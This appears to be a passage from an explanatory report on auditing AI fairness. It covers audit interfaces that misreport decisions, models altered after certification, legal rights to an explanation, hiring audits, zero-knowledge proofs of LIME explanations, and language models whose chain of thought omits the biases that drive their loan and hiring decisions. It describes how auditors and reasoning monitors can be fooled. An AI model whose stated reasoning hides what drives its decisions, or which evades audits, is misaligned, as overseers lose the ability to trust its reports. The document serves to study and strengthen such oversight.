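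In a simulation with census data, the real model approved women at 24% of the rate for men. The platform began to look compliant, with an apparent ratio of 0.8, when its audit interface reported 32% of the refusals of women as approvals. At that level, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time, using 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons. With about 340 comparisons, detection was almost certain. But when the total number of queries is fixed, making more comparisons leaves fewer queries for estimating the disparity.

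These results hold only if the platform does not recognise the auditor on its public site and show them different output. Auditors can make this harder by disguising their identity. The auditor must also learn the error rate of the guesses from an independent source, such as a census. If the platform could persuade the auditor that the guesses were often wrong, the auditor would set a more lenient alarm and mistake manipulation for noise.

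A mismatch between two data sources doesn't prove that a platform meant to mislead the auditor. Researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections, but a technical fault could also cause such differences. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues sensibly judge separately whether the decisions reported to the auditor are fair and whether the two sources agree, since a platform can fail either test without failing the other.

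### When the model changes after the audit

An honest explanation and a representative sample still describe only the model that the organisation presented. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how unfair a company's model could become after it passes an audit. In their setting, the auditor checks the decisions for at most $B$ people in a dataset. The company may then deploy any model that makes the same decisions for those people. Let $N$ be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap: those it refused in the favoured group and those it approved in the other one. Let $s_{\max}$ be the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses whom to check, the company can increase the gap by at least

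$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},$$

or by nothing if $B$ exceeds $N$. The reasoning is short. Each check protects at most one of the $N$ decisions, so at least $N-B$ remain open, and reversing one of them widens the gap by at least $1/s_{\max}$.

Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group and the certified model approves half of both, so $N = 500 + 500 = 1{,}000$. If the auditor checks 200 people, the company can still create a gap of $(1{,}000-200)/1{,}000$, or 80 percentage points. If the certified model instead approved 60% of one group and 40% of the other, $N$ would be 800, and the company could add 60 points to the existing 20, for the same total. With equal groups, the final gap is always $1 - B/s_{\max}$, so in the first example the auditor would have to check 1,000 of the 2,000 people to rule out any increase.

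Representative samples do worse on this measure. To protect as many decisions as possible, the auditor in the first example would check only refusals in one group and only approvals in the other. That sample would show a gap of 100 points even if the model were perfectly fair. If the sample must contain 100 people from each group and show a gap of at most 5 points, only 105 of the 200 checks can fall on decisions that the company would want to reverse, and the possible increase rises from 80 to 89.5 points. An auditor who wants an accurate estimate of the certified model's fairness therefore gives up some protection against later changes.

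The bound assumes that the company knows exactly whom the auditor checked and can assign any decision to anyone else. Ordinary models are less flexible, because changing the decision for one person tends to change it for similar people, including audited ones. When Verma and colleagues tested logistic regression and neural networks on three standard datasets, the gaps grew by less than the bound. With logistic regression on COMPAS, there was little room for change once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. The 80 points are therefore a worst case, which matters for what a certificate can guarantee but poorly predicts what a typical lender would do.

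A gap that large would also be obvious to anyone who counted decisions after the audit. Verma and colleagues suggest repeated audits and monitoring of the deployed model to close the loophole. Cryptographic proofs that the deployed model is the audited one would address it more directly. Without either, an audit certifies the decisions the auditor checked, but the more freely the company can change its model, the less the auditor can infer about the rest.

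## What explanations can people and auditors demand, and can they verify them?

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed the customer, known in court as CK, as not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency later gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency explained the score only by saying that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". CK could not tell from this how the agency had reached its result, or whether the explanation was true.

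### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a genuine right to an explanation. The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

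The Austrian court that referred the case had considered a much more demanding standard. Its expert wanted CK to receive the data the agency had used, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can determine that the decision was based on it.

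The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK must receive an explanation of what the agency "actually applied", so a false explanation breaks the law. The agency would also have to explain any difference between the score it reported and the assessment it used. But the ruling gives CK no way to check that the explanation is accurate. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A regulator or judge may therefore be able to verify an explanation that the customer cannot.

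The list of other people's scores would have been the most useful item in the expert's proposal for someone who suspects discrimination, because an explanation of one decision cannot show how the agency treats other groups.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a second right: people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring. Unlike the GDPR right, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it also helps an applicant whom a manager rejected on a model's advice. It sets no standard of accuracy beyond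 "clear and meaningful".

It is not entirely clear whether people can already use this right in December 2026. The Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026. But an amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July and, according to its recitals, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1, which is postponed. A company could argue that nobody can rely on the article until those rules apply.

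The amendment also gives more power to the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act. The office may appoint independent auditors, order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explanations of them, and fine companies for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, so they would not usually cover a bank's ordinary credit model.

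Another new provision, Article 4a, allows organisations to process sensitive data such as race when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That removes one obstacle to counting decisions by group. But one condition is that no other party may access the data, so an outside auditor may have to ask the organisation to run the tests.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law is more explicit about accuracy. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of their right to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The regulation's official interpretation requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and forbids leaving out a principal reason.

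The lender can nevertheless choose how to identify the principal reasons. The official interpretation describes two acceptable methods for a scoring system. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, and the other with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. In this invented example, they give different answers:

| Factor | This applicant | All applicants, average | Applicants who just passed, average |
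|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 20 | 30 |

This person falls furthest short on income (by 20 points) when compared with all applicants, but on credit history (by 15 points) when compared with those who just passed. The scoring system is the same in both cases. Changing the comparison group has the same effect here as changing the background data in SHAP.

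The notice does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or include the points. An applicant who reads "length of credit history" therefore has a legal right to an accurate reason but no practical way to check it. If the lender took the reason from an attribution method that identified the wrong feature, the lender might not know the notice was inaccurate either.

### Hiring tools that passed an audit

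New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to provide selection rates by group, but not explanations. An unfaithful explanation cannot mislead an auditor who only counts decisions, but the result depends on which decisions the auditor pools. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can change the result.

The researchers obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records covered about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The games measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from people chosen at random from its database. The model gave each applicant a score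 between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Applicants it did not recommend were unlikely to reach a human recruiter.

American regulators usually look for adverse impact with the four-fifths rule. They divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and a disparate impact ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of black applicants. The lowest ratio is $52.5/58.3 = 0.90$, which passes. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also found no problem.

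Bommasani and colleagues then applied the rule to each position separately, following American guidelines for employers. They included positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and corrected for the false positives that come from running hundreds of tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| The group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
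| Further applications recommended if the group had matched the most selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These figures probably understate the problem, because only about 40% of applicants stated their race and many positions had too few of those applicants to test.

Pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps. Suppose 200 people from each of two groups apply for a warehouse job and another 200 from each apply for a finance job. The warehouse model selects 55% of group A and 65% of group B, while the finance model selects 60% of A and 42% of B. In finance, the ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.70, a clear failure. Pooled over both jobs, the rates are 57.5% and 53.5%, and the ratio is 0.93. Co-author Sarah Bana described roughly this pattern in an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). But adverse impact against white applicants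 was rare, occurring in only 0.5% of positions. Much of the effect may therefore be dilution, with large gaps in some positions averaged with small gaps in many others.

According to Bommasani and colleagues, New York City's guidance on Local Law 144 lets a vendor give an auditor data from many employers, and the guidance's worked example seems to combine all of it. They recommend measuring adverse impact for each position. Bana told Dunham that the hiring firm, not the vendor, is legally exposed, which gives employers their own reason to ask for those figures.

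An explanation probably would not have revealed what the pooled audit missed. The study did not test any explanation method, but the models' inputs were measures of how people played the games. A feature attribution could have shown that processing speed counted against a rejected applicant, but it could not have included race. A description of the training process would not have suggested a problem either. The company says it tries to remove bias from every model, and an earlier study by outside researchers, which the company funded, found that seven of its models were trained with constraints against adverse impact.

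Explanations could be more useful after the count. Stanford University (2026) reported that researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased. For a position with a large gap, an auditor could divide the gap among the game measures, as Begley and colleagues did with census incomes, and see which contributed most. That would help the vendor repair the model or defend the measure as relevant to the job. The study does not show that any employer broke the law, because it had no data on how well applicants would have performed and could not establish whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well.

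### What each kind of access allows

The Stanford researchers needed only decision records that included race to find the gaps, but checking an explanation requires more access. The table shows the main kinds of access, using a lender as the example.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Past outputs only | How approval rates differ between groups, if the records include group membership | Whether the model responds to race or to something correlated with it |
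| Chosen queries | Whether changing race changes a decision; whether a counterfactual explanation is true; what LIME gives when the auditor runs it | Whether the queries reach the model that real applicants face |
| Training data | Whether past decisions were skewed, or a group is missing | What the trained model does with the data |
| Model weights | Gradient-based explanations; the organisation's own explanation, rerun with its settings | Where a bias came from; whether this is the model in use |

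Cen and Alur argue that auditors should, at a minimum, be able to query the model. Queries provide evidence about the specific system under audit, including how it would behave on cases that have not yet arisen, and they work for any type of model. Cen and Alur add that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the queries reach the deployed model. A platform can connect the audit interface to a different one.

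Casper and colleagues describe how an auditor with access to the weights can search harder for inputs that make the model fail, study its internal workings and retrain it slightly to see how it changes. This access usually includes the source code and training procedure, but the auditor has to request the training data separately. Documentation and internal test results help the auditor decide what to test. If a lender's staff had noticed a problem with certain postcodes, for example, an auditor could start there. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access and methods they used, because a clean result means much less after a few hundred queries than after a full inspection.

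Access can also be indirect. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen people through 495 models to find out how applicants would have fared in jobs they never applied for. Each of the 939 people they got results for would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models, although in reality many applicants received none. An explanation from a single employer could not have revealed this. But the researchers had to rely on the company to run the right models correctly, as must anyone who asks an organisation to explain its own decisions.

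### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Cryptography can remove part of that reliance. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs to show that a company computed a LIME explanation correctly from a confidential model.

The company begins with a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights and published before any customer applies. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the company cannot later find different weights that match it. The company also commits to the LIME settings or publishes them. From then on, each customer receives a decision, an explanation and a proof, which establishes four things:

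1. *The altered copies are random.* The company has committed to one secret random number, and the customer sends another. A fixed public function turns their sum into the altered copies of the customer's data. Neither side controls the result, so the company cannot keep drawing samples until it gets a flattering explanation.
2. *The weights on the copies are correct.* LIME's exponential formula for these weights is awkward to prove, so the proof instead compares each value with a table calculated in advance.
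3. *The model's outputs are genuine.* The proof shows that the committed model produced the prediction for every copy.
4. *The linear model fits as well as it should.* Repeating the whole fitting procedure inside a proof would be slow, so the proof only checks the answer.

The check in step 4 uses a standard result from optimisation. Let $\ell(w)$ be the quantity that LIME minimises, its weighted error plus a penalty on large coefficients, and let $w^*$ be the best possible coefficients. A related problem, called the dual, supplies a number $g$ that can never exceed $\ell(w^*)$. Therefore

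$$\ell(w) - \ell(w^*) \le \ell(w) - g.$$

If the company's coefficients give $\ell(w) = 10.02$ and it can show a valid lower bound $g = 10.00$, an auditor can tell without finding $w^*$ that $\ell(w)$ is within 0.02 of the best possible value.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on census incomes and two credit datasets, with 300 altered copies per explanation. They also tried BorderLIME, which first searches for a nearby point where the decision changes and then explains the model there. This helps when an applicant is so far from any such point that every altered copy gets the same decision, leaving LIME no difference in decisions to explain. For neural networks, average resource use was as follows.

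| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

Checking a proof takes the customer little computation. Producing one took the company's side a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory, for neural networks with only two layers of 16 units. The proof software required rounding the weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A lender with a small model could probably spend a minute on a proof for each refusal. The experiments do not show how much computation a much larger model would need.

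A proof of this kind would have addressed much of the Austrian court's question. CK could have checked that her explanation came from the same model as the decision, and the agency could have kept its formula secret. The proof would not have shown that the agency held correct data about her, because ExpProof assumes that the customer supplies the input. Customers also have to confirm that they all received proofs for the same published commitment. And a company could look for LIME settings that produce flattering explanations before committing to them, unless a regulator prescribed the settings.

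The larger gap is faithfulness, because a misleading explanation can come with a valid proof. The proof certifies that the company followed LIME's procedure, including any altered copies that describe impossible applicants. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot stop a company from training a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations. Preventing that would require a further proof about the training. Other researchers have built zero-knowledge proofs that a confidential model satisfies a chosen fairness measure, and an auditor concerned about disparities would learn more from one of those.

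## Does a language model's written reasoning reveal its biases?

Many language models, when asked to decide on a loan application, write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, appeals to auditors because it discusses the specific case in ordinary words and requires no background data or altered copies of the application. It can also mention a factor that nobody had thought to test. If the model writes that an applicant's religion counts against them, the auditor has found a likely bias just by reading.

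However, a chain of thought is an output of the model, not a record of its computation. A language model computes each piece of text from everything before it, so its decision depends on both the reasoning and the original input, including the applicant's name. The name can therefore influence the decision without appearing in the reasoning, either directly or by leading the model to focus on the applicant's strengths or weaknesses. In the second case, the decision may depend on the stated reasons, but the text omits what led the model to them.

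Written reasoning can be unreliable even when a model isn't concealing anything. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to grade-school maths problems often come with invalid written steps, especially on harder problems. The paper also cites evidence that models struggle to evade monitoring on tasks they can't do without written reasoning. That evidence is of little help to someone auditing a lender, because a model can probably accept or reject a short application without written reasoning.

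*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) describes an early demonstration by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who had models reason about questions designed to bring out social stereotypes. The models often gave the stereotyped answer and justified it on other grounds, without mentioning the feature that had influenced them.

### Searching for what the reasoning omits

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, call a factor an unverbalised bias if it shifts a model's decisions but the model does not cite it as a reason in its chain of thought. They built an automated search for such factors that needs only query access:

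1. *Propose factors.* The search sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and lists factors that might sway a biased person. It never sees the audited model's answers.
2. *Write pairs.* A second language model edits each application twice, once to add or strengthen the factor and once to remove or reverse it. A third rates a sample of the pairs, and the search drops the factor if over a quarter of them contain other changes that could matter.
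3. *Drop openly discussed factors.* If the audited model cites the factor in more than 30% of its reasoning about the original applications, the factor is not hidden.
4. *Query the model on both versions* and collect the pairs where the decision flips.
5. *Read the reasoning for the flipped pairs.* If it cites the factor in more than 30% of them, the search drops the factor.
6. *Test whether the flips lean one way.*

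Let $D^+$ be the number of applications that the model approves only with the factor, and $D^-$ the number it approves only without it. Over $n$ applications, the factor shifts the approval rate by

$$\Delta = \frac{D^+ - D^-}{n}.$$

Some decisions flip by chance, because the models choose their words partly at random. Chance flips should go each way about equally often. McNemar's test measures whether the flips are too lopsided for that, using

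$$\chi^2 = \frac{(D^+ - D^-)^2}{D^+ + D^-}.$$

A search through many factors will produce some lopsided results by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the usual 5% significance level by the number of factors they test. For the loan decisions of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, 84 factors passed step 3, so each needed a p-value below $0.05/84$, or about 0.0006. The search starts with 200 applications and adds more in stages. It stops testing a factor early if the evidence is already overwhelming or if the factor has almost no chance of reaching significance.

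### A sentence about religion

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. In the rejection, it treated the applicant's debts relative to income as an insurmountable problem. In the approval, it found that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. It did not cite religion as a factor in either decision.

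A single flip could be chance, but the pattern across 2,500 applications was not. The model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 approvals, with a p-value of about one in a million. Flips of roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 128 against it would fit these figures:

$$\frac{220 - 128}{2{,}500} = 3.7\%, \qquad \chi^2 = \frac{92^2}{348} \approx 24.$$

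The model cited religion in about 43 of the 348 flipped cases (12.4%). This is well below the 30% limit, so the search reported an unverbalised bias.

Another pair shows how a legitimate reason can hide a bias. The applicant was a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564 and a poor credit score. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income suspiciously high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved him. An auditor who saw either explanation alone would find it sensible, since a lender should notice an implausible income. The auditor would have to compare the two to see that the model applied this check to only one version. Across 1,490 applications, the model favoured ethnic minorities by 6.0 points, but it cited ethnicity in only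 1.7% of the cases where the decision flipped.

### Seven models and three tasks

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on 1,336 hiring cases, each a résumé with a job description, and on 2,500 loan and 1,500 university applications that they had generated. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3. All date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

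| Task | Whom the models favoured | Models affected | Shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 of 7 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black applicants, mostly signalled by name | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Racial or ethnic minorities | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
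| Loans | Applicants with fluent English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Applicants who wrote formally | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Racial or ethnic minorities | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

The researchers count 52 biases, but many come from different edits that test the same trait, such as changing pronouns and changing first names. The gender and race results in hiring match what Karvonen and Marks had found by hand on the same résumés. The preferences for Spanish, fluent English and formal writing were new.

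Every shift by gender favoured women, and every shift by race favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they did not test this. An auditor can't tell from the direction of these shifts which group gets more approvals overall, because approvals also depend on the model's other inputs.

A model's written reasoning may rarely cite a factor in one task but often cite it in another. In loan decisions, Gemma 3 12B cited the quality of the applicant's English in only 1% of flipped cases. In hiring, the same factor shifted decisions by 21.5 points, and the reasoning cited it 79% of the time. An auditor who saw only the hiring results would have been wrong to expect the reasoning to cite the factor as often in lending.

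Training a model to reason at length did not make it more likely to mention the factors that influenced its decisions. QwQ-32B has such training, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, built on the same base model, does not. On the loan task, each had three unverbalised biases and cited about 97% of the factors that significantly shifted its decisions. In earlier work, however, Chua and Evans found that reasoning models acknowledged the influence of a planted hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that a model can more easily report an explicit hint than a preference it learned in training.

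The 97% is less encouraging than it looks, because the factors tested include ordinary lending criteria, such as income and debt, which we would expect a model to discuss. The few factors the model left out included race and gender.

### How far to trust the search

The edits may change more than the factor under test. Replacing an elite university with a community college, for example, often changed the type of degree as well. The quality check removed 235 of 556 proposed factors, including this one, but it is imperfect. A researcher rated 75 pairs by hand on the same five-point scale, and the ratings were within one point of the language model's in 80% of cases, but a one-point difference can change a pass to a fail. Some factors are also inherently confounded, since a first name can suggest social class as well as race, and spelling mistakes can suggest carelessness as well as a foreign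 first language.

For example, the preference for Spanish might be a preference for languages or for an ethnic group. In a follow-up with 200 résumés, adding fluent Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points in four models, while French and German made little difference. This suggests the preference is for an ethnic group, but the samples were small, no result passed the full test, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, the model that had shown the original bias.

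A language model also judges whether the reasoning cites a factor. This judge agreed with two human annotators on 84 of 100 examples. Most of its errors were saying that the reasoning cited a factor when it did not, which makes the search miss real biases rather than report false ones. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the search found 34 of 40 hidden biases, and the judge's errors caused all six misses.

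The search also misses some biases because of how it defines citing. If a model writes that the applicant's ethnicity is irrelevant, the search counts this as citing ethnicity. It would therefore miss a model that regularly disclaimed race and then decided by it, which an auditor would especially want to catch. The search can also err in the other direction, because the judge does not recognise proxies. If a model cites an activity closely associated with one ethnic group, the search would overlook that clue.

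The exact choice of a 30% limit makes little difference, because models tended to cite a factor either often or hardly ever. Only 8% of the factors that produced any flips had a citation rate between 20% and 40%. But the rate is hard to interpret because some flips happen by chance. In the religion example, if 128 applications flipped against the minority religion by chance, about as many probably flipped in its favour by chance. That would leave 92 flips caused by religion, or 26% of the total. A model that honestly cited religion in exactly those 92 cases would still fall below 30%, and the search would report its bias as unverbalised. The 43 cases in which Claude cited religion could be nearly half of the flips that religion caused.

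The result for ethnicity does not have this problem. The same calculation gives about 150 flips. Ethnicity caused about 89 of them, and the model cited it in only two or three. An auditor could tell the two situations apart by running each unaltered application twice to measure how often decisions flip by chance.

The significance tests are a better guide than the published confidence intervals. For a third of the 52 biases, the 95% interval includes zero, which seems to contradict the tests. The researchers probably used a formula meant for two separate groups of applicants, although each application serves as its own comparison. For Claude's shift by ethnicity, the interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points, about twice as wide as the paired test implies.

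Finding no bias is only weak evidence that a model is unbiased. The search tests a list of factors that a language model proposed after reading 30 applications, so it can miss a bias involving a factor that isn't on the list. At typical sample sizes, it reliably detects only shifts of about 4 to 5 points or more. When Arcuschin and colleagues ran it five times on the same model and loan data, it found a gender bias every time but an ethnicity bias only twice. An auditor concerned about a particular factor should add it to the list by hand, which the search allows.

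Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. The search measures the size of the shift and provides evidence that the model didn't disclose it, but people still have to decide whether the factor behind it is acceptable. For example, a lender might argue that careful writing is a sign of a careful borrower, while an auditor might reply that fluent English is a proxy for national origin.

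### When justifications differ between groups

Some researchers look for bias in the style of a model's explanations. In May 2026, Veldanda tested whether five models justify the same decision equally well to members of different groups, using 80 scenarios from hiring, medical triage, credit and law. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in a demographic signal such as a name. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to justify it.

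Veldanda compared the two justifications on eight measures, including length, number of distinct reasons, positivity of tone, reading level, and hedging. Hedging was measured by the frequency of words such as "might" and "unclear", with the strongest hedging words given extra weight. Paired justifications differed in length by 30 words on average, but the median difference was 13.5. The justifications differed on all eight measures, with p-values below $10^{-62}$.

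These p-values do not establish that the models treated groups differently. The tests ignored the direction of each difference and used only its size, which is above zero for any two texts that are not identical. The study had no control pairs from the same group, such as two white men's names, to measure how much a justification changes when any name changes. Without such pairs, an auditor can't separate the effect of the group from ordinary variation.

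The comparisons that kept the direction of the difference are more informative, but their results are much weaker. Justifications for women were 17 words longer than those for men and gave 1.25 more distinct reasons. Those for Muslims gave 1.55 fewer reasons than those for Christians. For racial minorities, the difference in length was about two words and not significant, and tone did not differ significantly for any group. These comparisons left out hedging, so the study doesn't show which groups received more hedged justifications. Four of the 25 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two. The finding about Muslims rests on only eight scenarios.

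Much of the difference in length comes from one model, Qwen3 32B, which sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for the other. Veldanda capped each response at 512 tokens (pieces of text) and removed the model's preliminary reasoning before measuring. If that reasoning counted toward the cap, a long stretch of it could have left no room for the justification.

Veldanda instructed two models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, but these instructions did not significantly reduce the differences in length, tone or hedging. Veldanda suggests that the models may have learned these inequalities in their initial training. But if the differences are mostly ordinary variation between any two prompts, an instruction about fairness would not remove them either.

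The prompt fixed the decision, so this study could not show bias in decisions. Unequal justifications may still be unfair in themselves, because someone who gets one vague sentence has less to contest than someone who gets three specific reasons. Equal justifications would not show that a lender's decisions are unbiased, since its model could write equally long and courteous letters to everyone while refusing one group far more often.

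### Reading the text beside paired tests

Written reasoning is most useful as a source of leads. In university admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast wrote that an applicant called Shanice was "likely underrepresented minority based on name", and counted diversity in her favour. An auditor can learn from this that the model infers race from names, then test whether changing the name changes the decision. The test is necessary because citing race doesn't establish that race affected the decision. Grok cited race in 67.5% of its reasoning about the original applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that both models have the same bias, but their search dropped the factor for Grok at step 3, before measuring any effect on its decisions.

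As the janitor's application shows, an auditor learns little from reasoning that never mentions race. A paired test can find a shift whether or not the reasoning mentions the factor. The cost is also modest, since Arcuschin and colleagues spent about $5,000 on queries for all seven models and three tasks.

Once a paired test has found a shift, an auditor can read the model's reasoning for many flipped pairs and look for a standard that changes with the group, such as doubts about a stated income. The auditor can then count how often the model raises those doubts for each group across all applications, not only the flipped ones. If it doubts one group's incomes more often when the applications are otherwise identical, the developer has a specific fault to repair. This works even if the text doesn't faithfully describe the computation, because the auditor is comparing outputs. *Chain-of-Thought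 Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. In one of its experiments, a monitor could tell when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, although seven kinds of internal analysis did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

Written reasoning is probably becoming less informative as models advance, according to *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training can make it more informative.

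Some new models write no reasoning. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) examines a type of decision model, introduced in September 2026, that returns only a probability for each possible answer. An auditor has no text to read but can query such a model 512 times in about one to three seconds. The probabilities also make paired tests more sensitive, because the auditor can measure small changes in them even when the decision stays the same.

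## Does access to a model's internals make bias easier to find?

A language model that never mentions race in its reasoning may still process it internally, and an auditor with access to the model's internals can look for it there. For each piece of text, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, using the lists from the previous layer. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers, so the auditor can't look up which one represents race.

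However, the auditor can often find a combination of numbers that tracks race. One way is to run the model on many applications twice, once with names common among black Americans and once with names common among white Americans, and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. If each activation had only two numbers, the averages might be (6, 3) and (2, 3). The difference, (4, 0), is a direction, and moving an activation along it takes it from what is typical of one group to what is typical of the other. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

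It is easy to read too much into such a direction, because three different findings sound alike:

- *The model encodes race.* Someone could work out an applicant's race from the activations.
- *Race affects the decision.* The decision changes when only the applicant's race changes.
- *Removing race changes the decision.* A gap between groups shrinks when someone takes the information about race out of the activations.

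Finding that a model encodes an applicant's race is not by itself evidence of bias. The model has to process the applicant's name to write them a letter, and names carry information about race.

### Race in the activations, equal decisions

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found that a model can encode an applicant's group without showing bias in its decisions. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and gave them to Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google. The model approved both groups at the same rates and with the same confidence. Yet the length of the difference between the groups' average activations grew from layer to layer, from zero to about 1,200.

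They then added this difference to the activations to see whether it could change decisions:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\mu.$$

Here $h$ is the activation for one application, $\mu$ is the black average minus the white average, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Subtracting $\alpha\mu$ pushes the activation towards the white average instead. Researchers call this technique steering. Steering at some middle layers reversed nearly all the decisions. In Gemma-3, pushing applications with white-associated names towards the black average had a large effect, while the reverse push had a much smaller one. Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern. Late layers of Gemma-3 hardly responded to steering, but the difference taken from those layers still changed decisions when the researchers inserted it at layer 24. The late layers therefore hold information about race that could affect a decision, but the model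 makes little use of it there.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing outputs is not enough, because a model with fair outputs can have a hidden bias that unusual prompts or light retraining bring out. That is a reasonable concern about how robust the model's fairness is, but the steering results are much weaker evidence about how it treats ordinary applicants. The nonzero strengths they tested ranged from 5 to 40, so even the smallest change was five times the average difference between paired applications. Activations changed this much may be as unlike those that occur in ordinary use as SHAP's 25-year-old with 30 years of work experience is unlike a real applicant.

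### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

A model may treat groups equally on one kind of prompt but not on another. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real IT résumés, changed only the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With short prompts like those in earlier studies, the instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

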